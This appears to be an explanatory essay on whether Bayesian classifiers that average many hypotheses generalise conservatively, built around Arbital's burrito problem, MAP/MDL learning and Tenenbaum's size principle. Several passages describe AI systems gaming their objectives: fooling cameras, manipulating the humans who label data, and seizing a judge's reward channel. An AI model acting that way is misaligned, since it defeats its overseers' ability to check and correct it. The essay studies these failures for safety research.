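# Do Classifiers That Weigh Many Hypotheses Extrapolate Conservatively?

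## The burrito problem and what "conservative" means

The burrito problem is a thought experiment in AI safety. An AI system sees five burritos and five objects that are not burritos, and must make a sixth burrito that a person can safely eat. None of the ten objects contains poison, so the examples don't show whether poison matters. The problem comes from *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others wrote about AI alignment in the mid-2010s. The entry concerns a hypothetical advanced AI that carries out limited jobs for its users.

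Suppose the system learns the simplest rule that separates the ten objects, which might be "looks like a burrito and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen". A burrito laced with botulinum toxin satisfies that rule. The designer can add such a burrito to the examples and label it negative, but the system may still accept one containing ricin and, after a ricin example, one containing radioactive iodine-131. To make the system safe this way, the designer has to think of every poison in advance, along with everything else that can be wrong with a burrito.

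The remedy on Arbital is a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that counts as few things as possible as burritos. For example, "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower than "odd numbers". Simplicity keeps the rule from shrinking to "only these five objects", which would make a sixth burrito impossible. If this works, five burritos that happen to be free of poison can partly replace the long list of poisoned ones that would otherwise be needed.

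Designers may not have to build this caution in. A learner that weighs many rules against each other might already be cautious, because some of the rules will exclude poison. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested something close to this in March 2016, and Yudkowsky doubted it.

### Why the examples do not settle the matter

The burrito problem resembles an older one about smiley faces. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the fixed values of more capable machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, in which case a powerful one might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it requires a machine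 clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart does not decide which category they belong to. A machine can register every difference between a molecular smiley and a human face and still classify both as "smile". There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each way of sorting them into positive and negative is a different concept, which makes 2^(2^65536) concepts. Any realistic set of labelled images is consistent with an astronomical number of these. The images don't determine which one a machine adopts, which depends on how it generalises, or which one is preferred, which depends on what people want. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject tiny smileys if someone includes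 them among the negative examples, but someone has to think of them first, as in the poison problem.

Later researchers made this ambiguity testable. The *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every other face "SAD", so a classifier of expressions and a classifier of text fit equally well. The unlabelled images include faces whose expression and word don't match. The task is to produce both extrapolations and then ask a human which one was meant. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) likewise treat the right generalisation as underspecified when a shortcut fits every training label. They train a set of concepts that all fit the data but disagree on new inputs.

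### Hypotheses, weights and mixtures

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, here "burrito" or "not a burrito". It learns from labelled data, which are inputs that someone has already labelled. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label, or a probability of a label, to every possible input, including ones that nobody has seen yet.

In the Bayesian approach every hypothesis starts with a weight, its prior, which usually favours simple rules. The data turn the prior into a posterior, the weight after seeing the examples, by Bayes' rule:

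$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *D* is the labelled data, and *P(D | h)* is the probability that *h* gives to the labels that came with the examples. A learner can then use only the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP choice. Or it can average all of them by their weights. That average is the Bayesian mixture:

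$$P(\text{burrito} \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,h(x)$$

where *h(x)* is the probability that hypothesis *h* gives to the input *x* being a burrito.

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses. The broad one accepts anything that looks like a burrito and consists of ordinary organic matter, and its prior is 0.8. The narrow one adds "and is not poisonous", and its prior is 0.2. Both label all ten examples correctly, so *P(D | h)* is 1 for each and the posteriors stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The MAP choice is the broad rule, which accepts both wholesome and poisoned burritos. The mixture gives the wholesome burrito a probability of 1 and the poisoned one 0.8. If the learner lacked the narrow hypothesis, averaging would give both burritos a probability of 1.

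Much therefore depends on which hypotheses are in the sum. Realisability is the assumption that the true rule is among them. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the previous year, Jessica Taylor called this assumption unrealistic, since hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the universe is too big to fit. She looked at a weaker condition, a "grain of truth", which requires that for some constant *k*, every labelling rule *f* satisfies *Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k*, where *Q* is the learner's prior and *P* is an unknown better one. The learner may underrate a good rule by up to a factor of *k* but may not leave it out. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner could do fairly well under this condition, and avoid catastrophes, in at least some settings. In the burrito problem, "not poisonous" can start with a small weight but not zero, because Bayes'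 rule can't raise a prior of zero.

A poisoned burrito is also an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning a kind of input that the training data rarely or never contained. Rejecting an OOD input is sometimes a mistake. Taylor gave the example of a classifier trained on house cats and dogs, which may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats and would be cautious but wrong if it refused to classify a lion as a cat.

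### The exchange of March 2016

Yudkowsky had described the danger of a system that learns the simplest burrito concept and then makes whatever is most burrito-like under that concept. In a comment of 16 March, Christiano (2016) proposed putting a probability distribution over what counts as a burrito and making the thing most likely to be one. This works in the two-hypothesis example, where the wholesome burrito scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.8. Christiano added that everything depends on having a good distribution, and that Yudkowsky's own approach depends on one too.

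Yudkowsky, replying to Christiano, was not convinced that changing "most burrito-like" to "most likely a burrito" removes the problem. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. A system that raises the probability of "burrito" may remove every trace of staleness and then keep going along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale, until it reaches something no cook has ever produced. The mixture might prevent this if it contained the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, but he saw no guarantee that it would contain that hypothesis. He also imagined a learner that models how people judge burritos and then presents a weird object whose appearance makes people suddenly certain that it is a burrito.

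His reply leaves three conjectures open:

1. A mixture of simple concepts that predicts the known labels well may still reach its maximum at an extreme, non-conservative object.
2. Given enough imagination to come up with many hypotheses, trying to satisfy all of them well may amount to conservatism.
3. Simply maximising the mixture may turn out to be conservative in practice.

Satisfying all the hypotheses and maximising their average can give different answers, as Yudkowsky noted in passing. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.98 and another has weight 0.02. An object that is certainly acceptable under the heavy hypothesis and certainly unacceptable under the light one scores 0.98 in the mixture. An object that is acceptable with probability 0.97 under both scores 0.97. Maximising the mixture therefore picks the first object, while a search for something acceptable under both hypotheses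 picks the second. The difference matters a great deal if the light hypothesis is the one about poison.

Finally, Yudkowsky suggested that even if many hypotheses do produce caution in the end, it may be easier to make systems not far beyond human ability conservative directly than to rely on a rich enough mixture of hypotheses.

On 19 March, Christiano (2016) asked instead where the definition of a burrito comes from. He felt hopeless about getting a system to extend the concept in the intended way from examples alone. But the definition could be whatever some burrito judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can run. The system would then earn reward when the judge accepts its burritos. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system can learn it and earn high reward by making definite burritos, so ordinary training already pushes it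 towards caution. On this view, nobody has to do separate work on conservative concepts, except to understand the learner better. Christiano allowed that methods for spotting ambiguous cases could help to avoid mistakes, and that he and Yudkowsky might not really disagree there.

Yudkowsky found this puzzling, because generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal standard for burritos. Such a standard would have to cover all the poisons that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the judge was supposed to be a machine that no system could cheat, either by seizing the reward channel or by using a poison its builders had never heard of.

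Christiano answered that it depends on how strong the judge has to be. If it must be extremely powerful, he agreed that it looks hard to build. If it only has to be somewhat stronger than the burrito maker, the prospects are better. The judge could check, say, 1% of cases and use 50 times the maker's resources on each, which would increase the total resources used by only half. In other comments in the thread, which also appear under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, he suggested that the judge could also examine the steps of a plan before the system takes them and inspect the computation behind them. He thought the weaker judge would probably be enough, though he was not certain. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

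The argument holds if the judge is sound, but it changes the problem. A judge available during training can label the strange burritos that the system invents, so they are no longer unlike anything in the data. The original puzzle provides only ten labels. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to settle the matter. Christiano regarded it as an empirical question which problems learning can handle, and pointed to hand-coding's poor record against learning. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come only when a mistake is fatal, because tests on simple systems leave out the part of the assumption that matters.

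### Four meanings of "conservative"

Writers in this area use the word for different behaviours, and a system can have one of them without the rest.

On Arbital, "conservative" means having a narrow positive class. The system rejects things that differ from the known burritos, including some good burritos. Similarly, in Taylor's talk for MIRI, the cautious system may reject good sandwiches but does not accept toxic ones. A commenter on Arbital asked whether this is just a classifier that avoids false positives, meaning things it wrongly accepts. Another proposed a formula that penalises a false positive a hundred times more than a false negative and adds a penalty for complexity. The objection on Arbital was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty lies in ambiguities nobody knows about. The objection seems right. The formula can only penalise errors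 on labelled examples, and both rules in the two-hypothesis case make none, so a heavier penalty for false positives doesn't change their ranking.

An abstaining classifier, by contrast, withholds its answer on a strange burrito and refers the case to a person. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a story about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Yudkowsky also tells a version and says it may not be true. They want a classifier that recognises that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks a person about such cases. It should ask only when necessary, because a system that refers everything to a human is of little use.

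Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models AI on the brain, describes a return to a safe default in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* (2020). In his sketch, a plan consists of many small pieces, each with its own predicted reward. The system can score the whole plan by the maximum, mean, or minimum of these predictions. If it uses the minimum, a low prediction for any one piece can rule out the plan, and Byrnes calls this end of the scale the most conservative. Such a system may find every plan unacceptable, so he adds that "do nothing" has to be acceptable automatically. Doing nothing is safer for a robot in an empty kitchen than for one halfway through an operation, and Byrnes agreed with a commenter that freezing forever would be a bad long-term strategy.

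Being conservative can also mean choosing typical examples. Taylor and colleagues want a system that, asked for a screwdriver after seeing 10,000 of them, would make "a pretty average screwdriver" and not an extremely tiny one, even if tiny ones are cheaper to produce. Arbital extends the idea to plans. A system asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could also build nanomachines to assemble one. Such a system would not need a narrow concept of a burrito. Even if its concept included poisonous ones, it could stay safe by making something near the middle of what it has seen. Arbital also warns that even a simple and narrow concept may contain a few dangerous instances, and that a strong enough search for some further quality could pick out exactly those.

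### Labelling inputs and searching for them

A spam filter or a medical scanner labels the inputs it is given, while the burrito maker has to search for an input with a high score. The same classifier can behave very differently in these two jobs. Suppose it wrongly accepts one object in a million. It is nearly flawless on random objects, but a search through a billion candidates will turn up about a thousand that it wrongly accepts. If any of these scores higher than the ordinary burritos, the search will return one of them instead of a burrito.

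Taylor and colleagues describe the naive method, which is to train a classifier and then produce the object that it accepts with the highest confidence. This works only if the negative examples in training resemble the bad objects that come up in use, but a search tends to turn up edge cases that the training set barely covers. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Taylor's talk gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labelled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny, calculated change to the image. Taylor and colleagues say that adding such cases to the training data helps less than one would hope, because people find many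 of the odd examples hard to label and the retrained networks have further weak points.

However, searching is not always riskier than labelling. In the two-hypothesis example, a mixture that labels everything above 50% as a burrito accepts the poisoned one, which scores 0.8, while a search for the highest score selects the wholesome one. With fresh and stale burritos, searching can be riskier. Labelling works well on anything a kitchen is likely to produce, but the search leads to unnaturally fresh burritos. Which is riskier depends on whether some hypothesis with substantial weight gives the extreme case a low score.

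### Causes and images

A poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce identical camera images, so a narrow boundary around images cannot separate them. Arbital therefore puts the conservative boundary around the causes of the sense data, which are the objects themselves as the system models them. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives a clear example of the failure, in which a system that has learned "this pattern of pixels" as its concept of a strawberry can succeed by holding a picture in front of its own webcam. A commenter on Arbital relayed a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose group trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead placed the block where it only appeared to the cameras to be in the slot. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

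Extra sensors will not always be enough, because the labels have causes too. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky describes one person placing objects before a camera while another presses a button for each strawberry. The resulting labels fit both "strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". If the second person mistakenly presses the button for a scarf, only the button hypothesis explains that label, so Bayes' rule moves weight towards it. More data of the same kind make this worse, and so do experiments, because a system that tests a convincing plastic strawberry will find that the button gets pressed. Asking people only partly helps, since the answer travels through the channel that the system might learn to manipulate.

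Taylor and colleagues separate this difficulty from the question of narrow and broad concepts by assuming, in the simplest case, that the learner receives each object as a detailed three-dimensional scan. The scan includes the toxin, so whether the system avoids it depends on the hypotheses and how the system uses them.

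## Using only the single best hypothesis

A maximum a posteriori (MAP) learner keeps the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and fit to the data, and ignores the rest:

$$h_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_h \; P(h)\,P(D \mid h)$$

This method picks the single best hypothesis and labels every later input with that hypothesis alone. In general, it is not cautious on unfamiliar inputs, which matters because most trained classifiers work roughly this way.

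### The shortest account of the data

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$h_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_h \; \left[-\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(D \mid h)\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, in a code that gives shorter names to more likely hypotheses. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the labels for someone who already has the hypothesis. Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total is the two-part form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) treat MAP and two-part MDL as the same thing. They note that some writers reserve the name MDL for one particular prior, but Poland and Hutter's results allow any prior.

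In the example with two burrito rules, the broad rule has a prior of 0.8 and takes 0.32 bits to encode, while the narrow rule has a prior of 0.2 and takes 2.32 bits. Neither rule needs any more bits to encode the labels, so the broad rule is better by two bits. The narrow rule's clause about poison saves no bits on the labels, so it can't make up the difference.

One poisoned burrito with a negative label would reverse this. If each rule allows a 1% chance that a label is wrong, encoding that label takes 6.6 bits under the broad rule and about 0.01 bits under the narrow one. But any clause that excludes this one burrito gives the same reduction. If "contains no botulinum toxin" is shorter to write than "is not poisonous", a MAP learner selects the shorter clause, which is why the designer on Arbital has to add one poison after another.

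Neural networks fit the same scheme. Engineers usually train a network to minimise its errors on the data plus a regularisation penalty, often on large weights. The penalty corresponds to the first term of the MDL sum and the errors to the second. Poland and Hutter therefore describe building a regularised network as a search for an MDL hypothesis within a certain class, though they add that some kinds of regularisation rest on a different theory. In practice, the search usually finds only a local optimum.

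### Why the simplest boundary is usually broad

In the number example on Arbital, "odd numbers" fits all seven labelled examples, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999. Adding "between 3 and 19" would lengthen the hypothesis by two numbers without improving its fit to the labels.

Something similar happens to classifiers that work on measurements. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Its boundary is a hyperplane, which is a point if there is one measurement, a line if there are two, and a flat surface if there are more. The classifier labels everything on one side positive, however far away it is. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *Ambiguity Detection* (2018) and in a revised version, *Open-Category Classification*. He wrote that regularisation finds a boundary that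 is simple to describe, but that the two regions it creates are "far too expansive".

Suppose that stale burritos score between 2 and 4 on a scale of freshness and fresh ones between 6 and 8. A logistic classifier, which is a linear classifier that reports a probability, might learn this rule:

$$P(\text{burrito} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x-5)}}$$

The classifier gives a burrito with a freshness of 7 a probability of 98%, and one with a freshness of 10 a probability of 99.995%. At a freshness of 100, higher than any kitchen could achieve, the probability is indistinguishable from 100%. The classifier is therefore most confident where it has no data. This is the mechanism behind the worry Yudkowsky raises in his reply to Christiano about a system that keeps moving along the line from stale to fresh.

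Regularising with a stronger penalty on large weights flattens the curve, but it reduces confidence near the data first and leaves the classifier confident far away. If the 2 in the exponent becomes 0.5, the probability for the ordinary burrito at 7 falls to 73%, while the probability for the impossible one at 100 stays at practically 1.

Turner's argument applies literally to linear classifiers. A neural network draws its final flat boundary through features that its earlier layers compute, so the regions can be curved in the original input space. The argument also depends on what counts as simple. With ten measurements, a hyperplane takes eleven numbers to specify, while a box with a lower and an upper limit on each measurement takes twenty. At eight bits per number, the box needs 72 more bits, so the prior favours the hyperplane by a factor of 2^72. But a ball takes only eleven numbers,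 ten for its centre and one for its radius, so a learner that describes its hypotheses as balls could well end up with a narrow rule as its single best one. The preference for broad rules therefore comes from the code, and most codes in common use give broad rules short descriptions.

### What a single hypothesis leaves out

A MAP learner gives the same answer whether its chosen hypothesis holds 99% of the posterior weight or 1%. Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the learner has to classify a burrito containing an unfamiliar mushroom. The heaviest hypothesis accepts the burrito and the other two reject it. The learner accepts it with complete confidence, although the two hypotheses that reject it hold 60% of the weight.

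More data fix this only if the competing rules predict different labels for them. Ten thousand more wholesome burritos would leave the broad and narrow rules at 0.8 and 0.2, because both rules predict every one of those labels. The rules that matter for caution are those that agree on everything familiar but differ on something unfamiliar, and a MAP learner drops all but one of them.

The hypothesis a MAP learner picks can also depend on how a programmer writes the hypotheses down. Suppose a burrito can safely contain at most θ grams of some additive, and θ is unknown. The posterior density is 2(1 − θ) between 0 and 1, which is highest at zero, so a MAP learner accepts none of the additive. If the programmer stores φ = √θ instead, the same beliefs have the density 4φ(1 − φ²), which peaks at φ = 0.58, or a third of a gram. A learner using θ therefore rejects a burrito with 0.2 grams, while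 one using φ accepts it, though they have identical beliefs. The Bayesian mixture gives this burrito a 64% chance of being acceptable in both cases. The mixture still depends on the prior, but not on the units or coordinates used to express it.

This problem arises with continuous parameters, where "highest" refers to a density. A countable list of hypotheses has no density to distort, but duplicates can cause similar trouble. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, observe that exchanging two hidden units in the same layer of a neural network leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the same behaviour can appear many times in the class. If a cautious behaviour has a total weight of 0.5 split equally among ten equivalent networks, each has only 0.05, and a single reckless network with 0.1 is selected instead. A mixture adds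 the weights of the copies, so the cautious behaviour counts for its full 0.5.

Finally, the method doesn't check whether an input is new. The learner chooses a hypothesis before the input arrives and then applies it. That hypothesis could in principle include a clause such as "answer 50% for anything unlike the examples", but the clause takes extra bits to specify and doesn't improve the fit to the examples.

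Poland and Hutter also study a variant, "dynamic" MDL, that partly accounts for rival hypotheses. It adds each possible label to the data in turn, finds the best hypothesis for each, and compares their scores. For the mushroom burrito, the best hypothesis that accepts it has weight 0.4 and the best that rejects it has weight 0.3, so after normalising, dynamic MDL gives it 57%. Ordinary MDL, which they call static, gives 100%, and the mixture gives 40%. Dynamic MDL takes account of the strongest rival but not of how many rivals there are, and it needs almost as much computation as the mixture.

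### How many mistakes each method can make

Poland and Hutter's main results compare the total error of the two approaches. At each step the learner receives an input, predicts the probability of each label, and then sees the true label. Its error at that step is the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, added up over the labels, so a prediction that is certain and wrong counts as 2. The true rule has to be among the hypotheses, with some prior weight *w*. The expected error, summed over an unlimited number of steps, then has these limits:

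$$\text{mixture: } \ln\frac{1}{w} \qquad\qquad \text{static MDL: } \frac{21}{w}$$

The limit for the mixture goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work on prediction. If the true rule takes 20 bits to write down, *w* is about one in a million. The mixture's total error is then at most 13.9, equivalent to about seven fully confident wrong predictions, while the limit for MDL is about 22 million.

MDL doesn't always do that badly, but Poland and Hutter give an example showing that the dependence on 1/*w* is real. Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal weight. The true one predicts that every label is positive. Each of the other 999 predicts that the labels turn negative at a different step, from the first to the 999th, and stay negative. At the first step the mixture gives "positive" 99.9%, because only one hypothesis disagrees, and its total error over all the steps is about 1.3. Dynamic MDL compares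 the best hypothesis for each label. Their weights are equal, so it gives "positive" 50% for 999 steps, with a total error of about 500. Static MDL uses only one hypothesis that still fits the data at each step. If hypotheses that switch earlier have even slightly more weight, it will wrongly predict a negative label with certainty 999 times in a row.

Dynamic MDL fails here by hesitating too much, so a large total error doesn't necessarily mean that a method is reckless. It isn't always a practical problem either. Poland and Hutter (2006) show in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that the total can be of order 1/*w* even when the hypotheses are only possible biases of a coin, if many false biases crowd around the true one. The error on any single toss still shrinks quickly, and the total is large only because tiny errors persist for a very long time. If biases with similar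 weights are spread out, the limit on MDL's total error falls to the order of log(1/*w*), like the mixture's. Poland and Hutter conclude that anyone using MDL should choose the hypotheses and the prior carefully.

These limits hold even for strange sequences of inputs, because the inputs can come from any mechanism. But they are less useful for the burrito problem than they seem, because they cap the total error without restricting when errors occur. Suppose the narrow rule, with its prior of 0.2, is true, and the first poisoned burrito arrives after a thousand wholesome ones. The mixture gives it an 80% probability of being wholesome, an error of 1.28, which is within the mixture's limit of ln 5, or 1.61. The MAP learner gives it 100%, an error of 2, which is also well within its limit. Both then see the label, drop the broad rule and never make the mistake again. This is excellent performance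 in a theory of sequential prediction, even though someone has eaten a poisoned burrito.

The theory also assumes realisability, and Poland and Hutter warn that both methods can fail badly without it. The mixture's advantage doesn't always hold for neural networks, some of which do better on changed inputs with the MAP choice than with a Bayesian average.

### Penalising false positives

If the trouble is that a learner accepts too much, an obvious remedy is to make wrong acceptances expensive. Written out, the formula that a commenter proposed on Arbital is:

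$$\text{loss} = 100(1-\lambda)\,\text{FPR} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{FNR} + \lambda R$$

FPR is the share of negative examples that the rule wrongly accepts, FNR is the share of positive examples that it wrongly rejects, *R* measures the rule's complexity, and λ sets how much complexity counts. Neither burrito rule makes an error on the ten labelled objects, so the factor of 100 has no effect and only λ*R* is left. This term is the same preference for simplicity that favoured the broad rule to begin with.

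A penalty can affect a rule's behavior where there are no labels only if it applies to something other than labelled errors. Turner, for example, proposed penalizing the volume of input space that a rule accepts.

The penalty on false positives helps close to the boundary, where the data leave doubt. If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the system should accept an object only when its probability of being a burrito exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. For the logistic classifier of freshness, this moves the cut-off from 5 to 7.3. The system then rejects borderline burritos, along with some good ones that score between 6 and 7.3, which may be the right trade-off for a spam filter or a medical test. It still accepts an object with a freshness of 100, because the penalty moves the existing boundary without adding a second one at higher freshness.

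The MAP learner gives the poisoned burrito a probability of 1, so it passes the 99% threshold. The mixture gives it 0.8, so it fails, while the wholesome burrito still passes. A strict threshold can thus make a classifier cautious about poison if the learner has kept the narrow hypothesis in its calculation.

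## Averaging hypotheses: when the mixture narrows

A Bayesian mixture includes the narrow burrito rule, but the wholesome burritos seen so far have left that rule's weight at 0.2. The weight rises if the learner also considers which burritos appeared, because five wholesome burritos in a row are somewhat more likely if the concept excludes poisoned ones than if it includes them.

### The size principle

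The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, built this idea into a Bayesian account of how people learn a concept from a few positive examples. He later extended the account with Thomas Griffiths. A hypothesis *h* is a set of items, and |*h*| is the number of items in it. Suppose someone picks each example at random from the concept itself, with every member equally likely and repeats allowed. If *h* is the concept, any particular example had a chance of 1/|*h*|, so a set *X* of *n* examples has the likelihood

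$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} |h|^{-n} & \text{if } h \text{ contains all } n \text{ examples} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Smaller hypotheses therefore make the same examples more likely, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, and psychologists call the assumption behind it strong sampling.

Under weak sampling, someone picks the inputs without regard to the concept and then labels them. A hypothesis that fits all the labels has a likelihood of 1, whatever its size, and one that doesn't fit has a likelihood of 0. For two hypotheses that both fit, the posterior odds are:

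$$\text{strong: } \frac{P(h_1 \mid X)}{P(h_2 \mid X)} = \left(\frac{|h_2|}{|h_1|}\right)^{n} \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \frac{P(h_1 \mid X)}{P(h_2 \mid X)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Suppose five good burritos score between 6 and 8 on the freshness scale. "Anything from 6 to 100" covers a stretch 47 times as long as "anything from 6 to 8", so strong sampling multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter interval by 47^5, or about 229 million. "Anything from 6 to 9" is only 1.5 times as long, so the odds against it grow by a factor of only 7.6. The mixture therefore falls off gradually just beyond the examples and is close to zero at a freshness of 100, where the logistic classifier was most confident. This decline requires some of the hypotheses to have an upper limit. Under weak sampling, the five burritos don't change the prior odds between these intervals.

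### A number concept worked through

In Arbital's number example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are positive, and 4, 14 and 28 are negative. Suppose the concept is a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the learner has five hypotheses, all of which fit the labels. The priors below are invented for illustration and favour short rules. The negative examples only exclude other hypotheses, such as "all numbers", so *n* is 4.

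| Hypothesis | Size | Prior, and posterior under weak sampling | Posterior under strong sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Primes | 25 | 0.2 | 0.011 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.478 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.049 | 0.427 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

"Odd numbers" starts with four times the weight of "odd numbers from 3 to 19". But if the concept were all the odd numbers, four random picks would all land between 3 and 19 only about once in 950 tries. After four such picks, the narrower rule is therefore ahead by 238 to 1.

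To find the mixture's probability for a new number, the learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that contain it:

| New number | Hypotheses that contain it | Weak sampling | Strong sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 11 or 17 | all except "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 97 | odd numbers; primes | 0.8 | 0.013 |
| 9 or 15 | odd numbers; odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 21 | odd numbers | 0.6 | 0.002 |

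Under weak sampling, the mixture gives 97 a higher probability than 9, although 97 is far from every example and 9 is in the middle of them. Averaging lowers the probability for 97 from the MAP learner's 1 to 0.8, so the mixture is only slightly more cautious. Under strong sampling, the probability for 97 falls with each positive example, from 0.8 before the first to 0.46, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.013.

Most of this narrowing comes from the likelihood and would happen without averaging. A MAP learner that assumes strong sampling picks "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and rejects 97 outright. It also accepts 9 with certainty, although "primes from 3 to 19" has nearly as much weight and excludes it. The mixture gives 9 a probability of 0.48, which is reasonable after only four examples.

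The numbers 7, 11 and 17 rank highest under both assumptions, and would with any other priors on these five hypotheses. Each belongs to every hypothesis that contains any new number, so no other new number can have more weight. A system that has to produce a fifth member of the concept can therefore make a safe choice without knowing how the examples arose, as Christiano's proposal suggests, though a search among hypotheses that give graded probabilities may behave differently. A rule requiring unanimity would reject even 7, because one hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 excludes it.

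That prior is generous, since there are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from 100 and there is no particular reason to favor this one. The hypothesis matters more if the data contain repeats. Suppose the learner sees each of the four positive numbers twice and treats them as eight independent draws. The probability of "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" then rises to 56%, and the probability for 7 falls to 44%. This is reasonable if the draws were independent, because eight random draws from a larger set would probably have included something else. But if someone copied the same four examples into the file twice, the learner has narrowed without any new evidence, and after enough copies it would reject every number except those four.

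### How people generalise from a few numbers

Tenenbaum tested the account on people with a task now called the number game. He showed eight people one or more random positive examples of a number concept and asked how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to it. After a single example, such as 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated numbers slightly higher if they resembled 16 in size or arithmetic properties. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" also fits these examples. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, their ratings dropped below one half for numbers more than two or three beyond the outermost examples.

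Tenenbaum's model used 5,083 hypotheses. Some were mathematical, such as odd numbers, squares and multiples of ten, and the rest were intervals of consecutive numbers. He compared the full model with two reduced ones. One averages the hypotheses but drops the size principle, which amounts to weak sampling. The other keeps the size principle but uses only the smallest hypothesis that fits. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings (R² = 0.91), compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% without averaging.

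The reduced model without the size principle does well after one example but doesn't narrow its generalizations as more arrive. The model that uses only the smallest hypothesis does well on the powers of two, where that hypothesis is much smaller than its rivals, but Tenenbaum found it too conservative elsewhere. After one example, it may accept almost nothing else. Averaging therefore makes a learner broader than the narrowest rule and more cautious than the broadest one.

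In another of his experiments, people learned invented words from photographs of objects. Those who heard a word for one toy animal generalised it loosely, while those who heard it for three dalmatians quickly settled on the most specific category. The full model's R² was 0.98, compared with 0.83 without the size principle and 0.76 without averaging. But most classifiers' problems are closer to a case where the hypotheses were rectangles in a space of continuous measurements. Narrowing to the most specific rule then took about 50 examples, because many rectangles of nearly the same size fit the data equally well.

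Eight people is a small sample, and later work supports averaging more firmly than it supports the size principle. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, collected 272,700 yes-or-no answers to a similar task. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted versions of Tenenbaum's model to these answers and measured the distance between model and people, where 0 is a perfect match. The full model's distance was 0.36. Using only the MAP hypothesis raised it to 0.60, while dropping the size principle lowered it slightly, to 0.33. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the size principle, because every reduced version gave mathematical rules half of the prior weight. When Bazigaran and Sohn adjusted that share to fit people, the full model's distance fell to 0.30, but they don't report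 doing the same for the version without the size principle.

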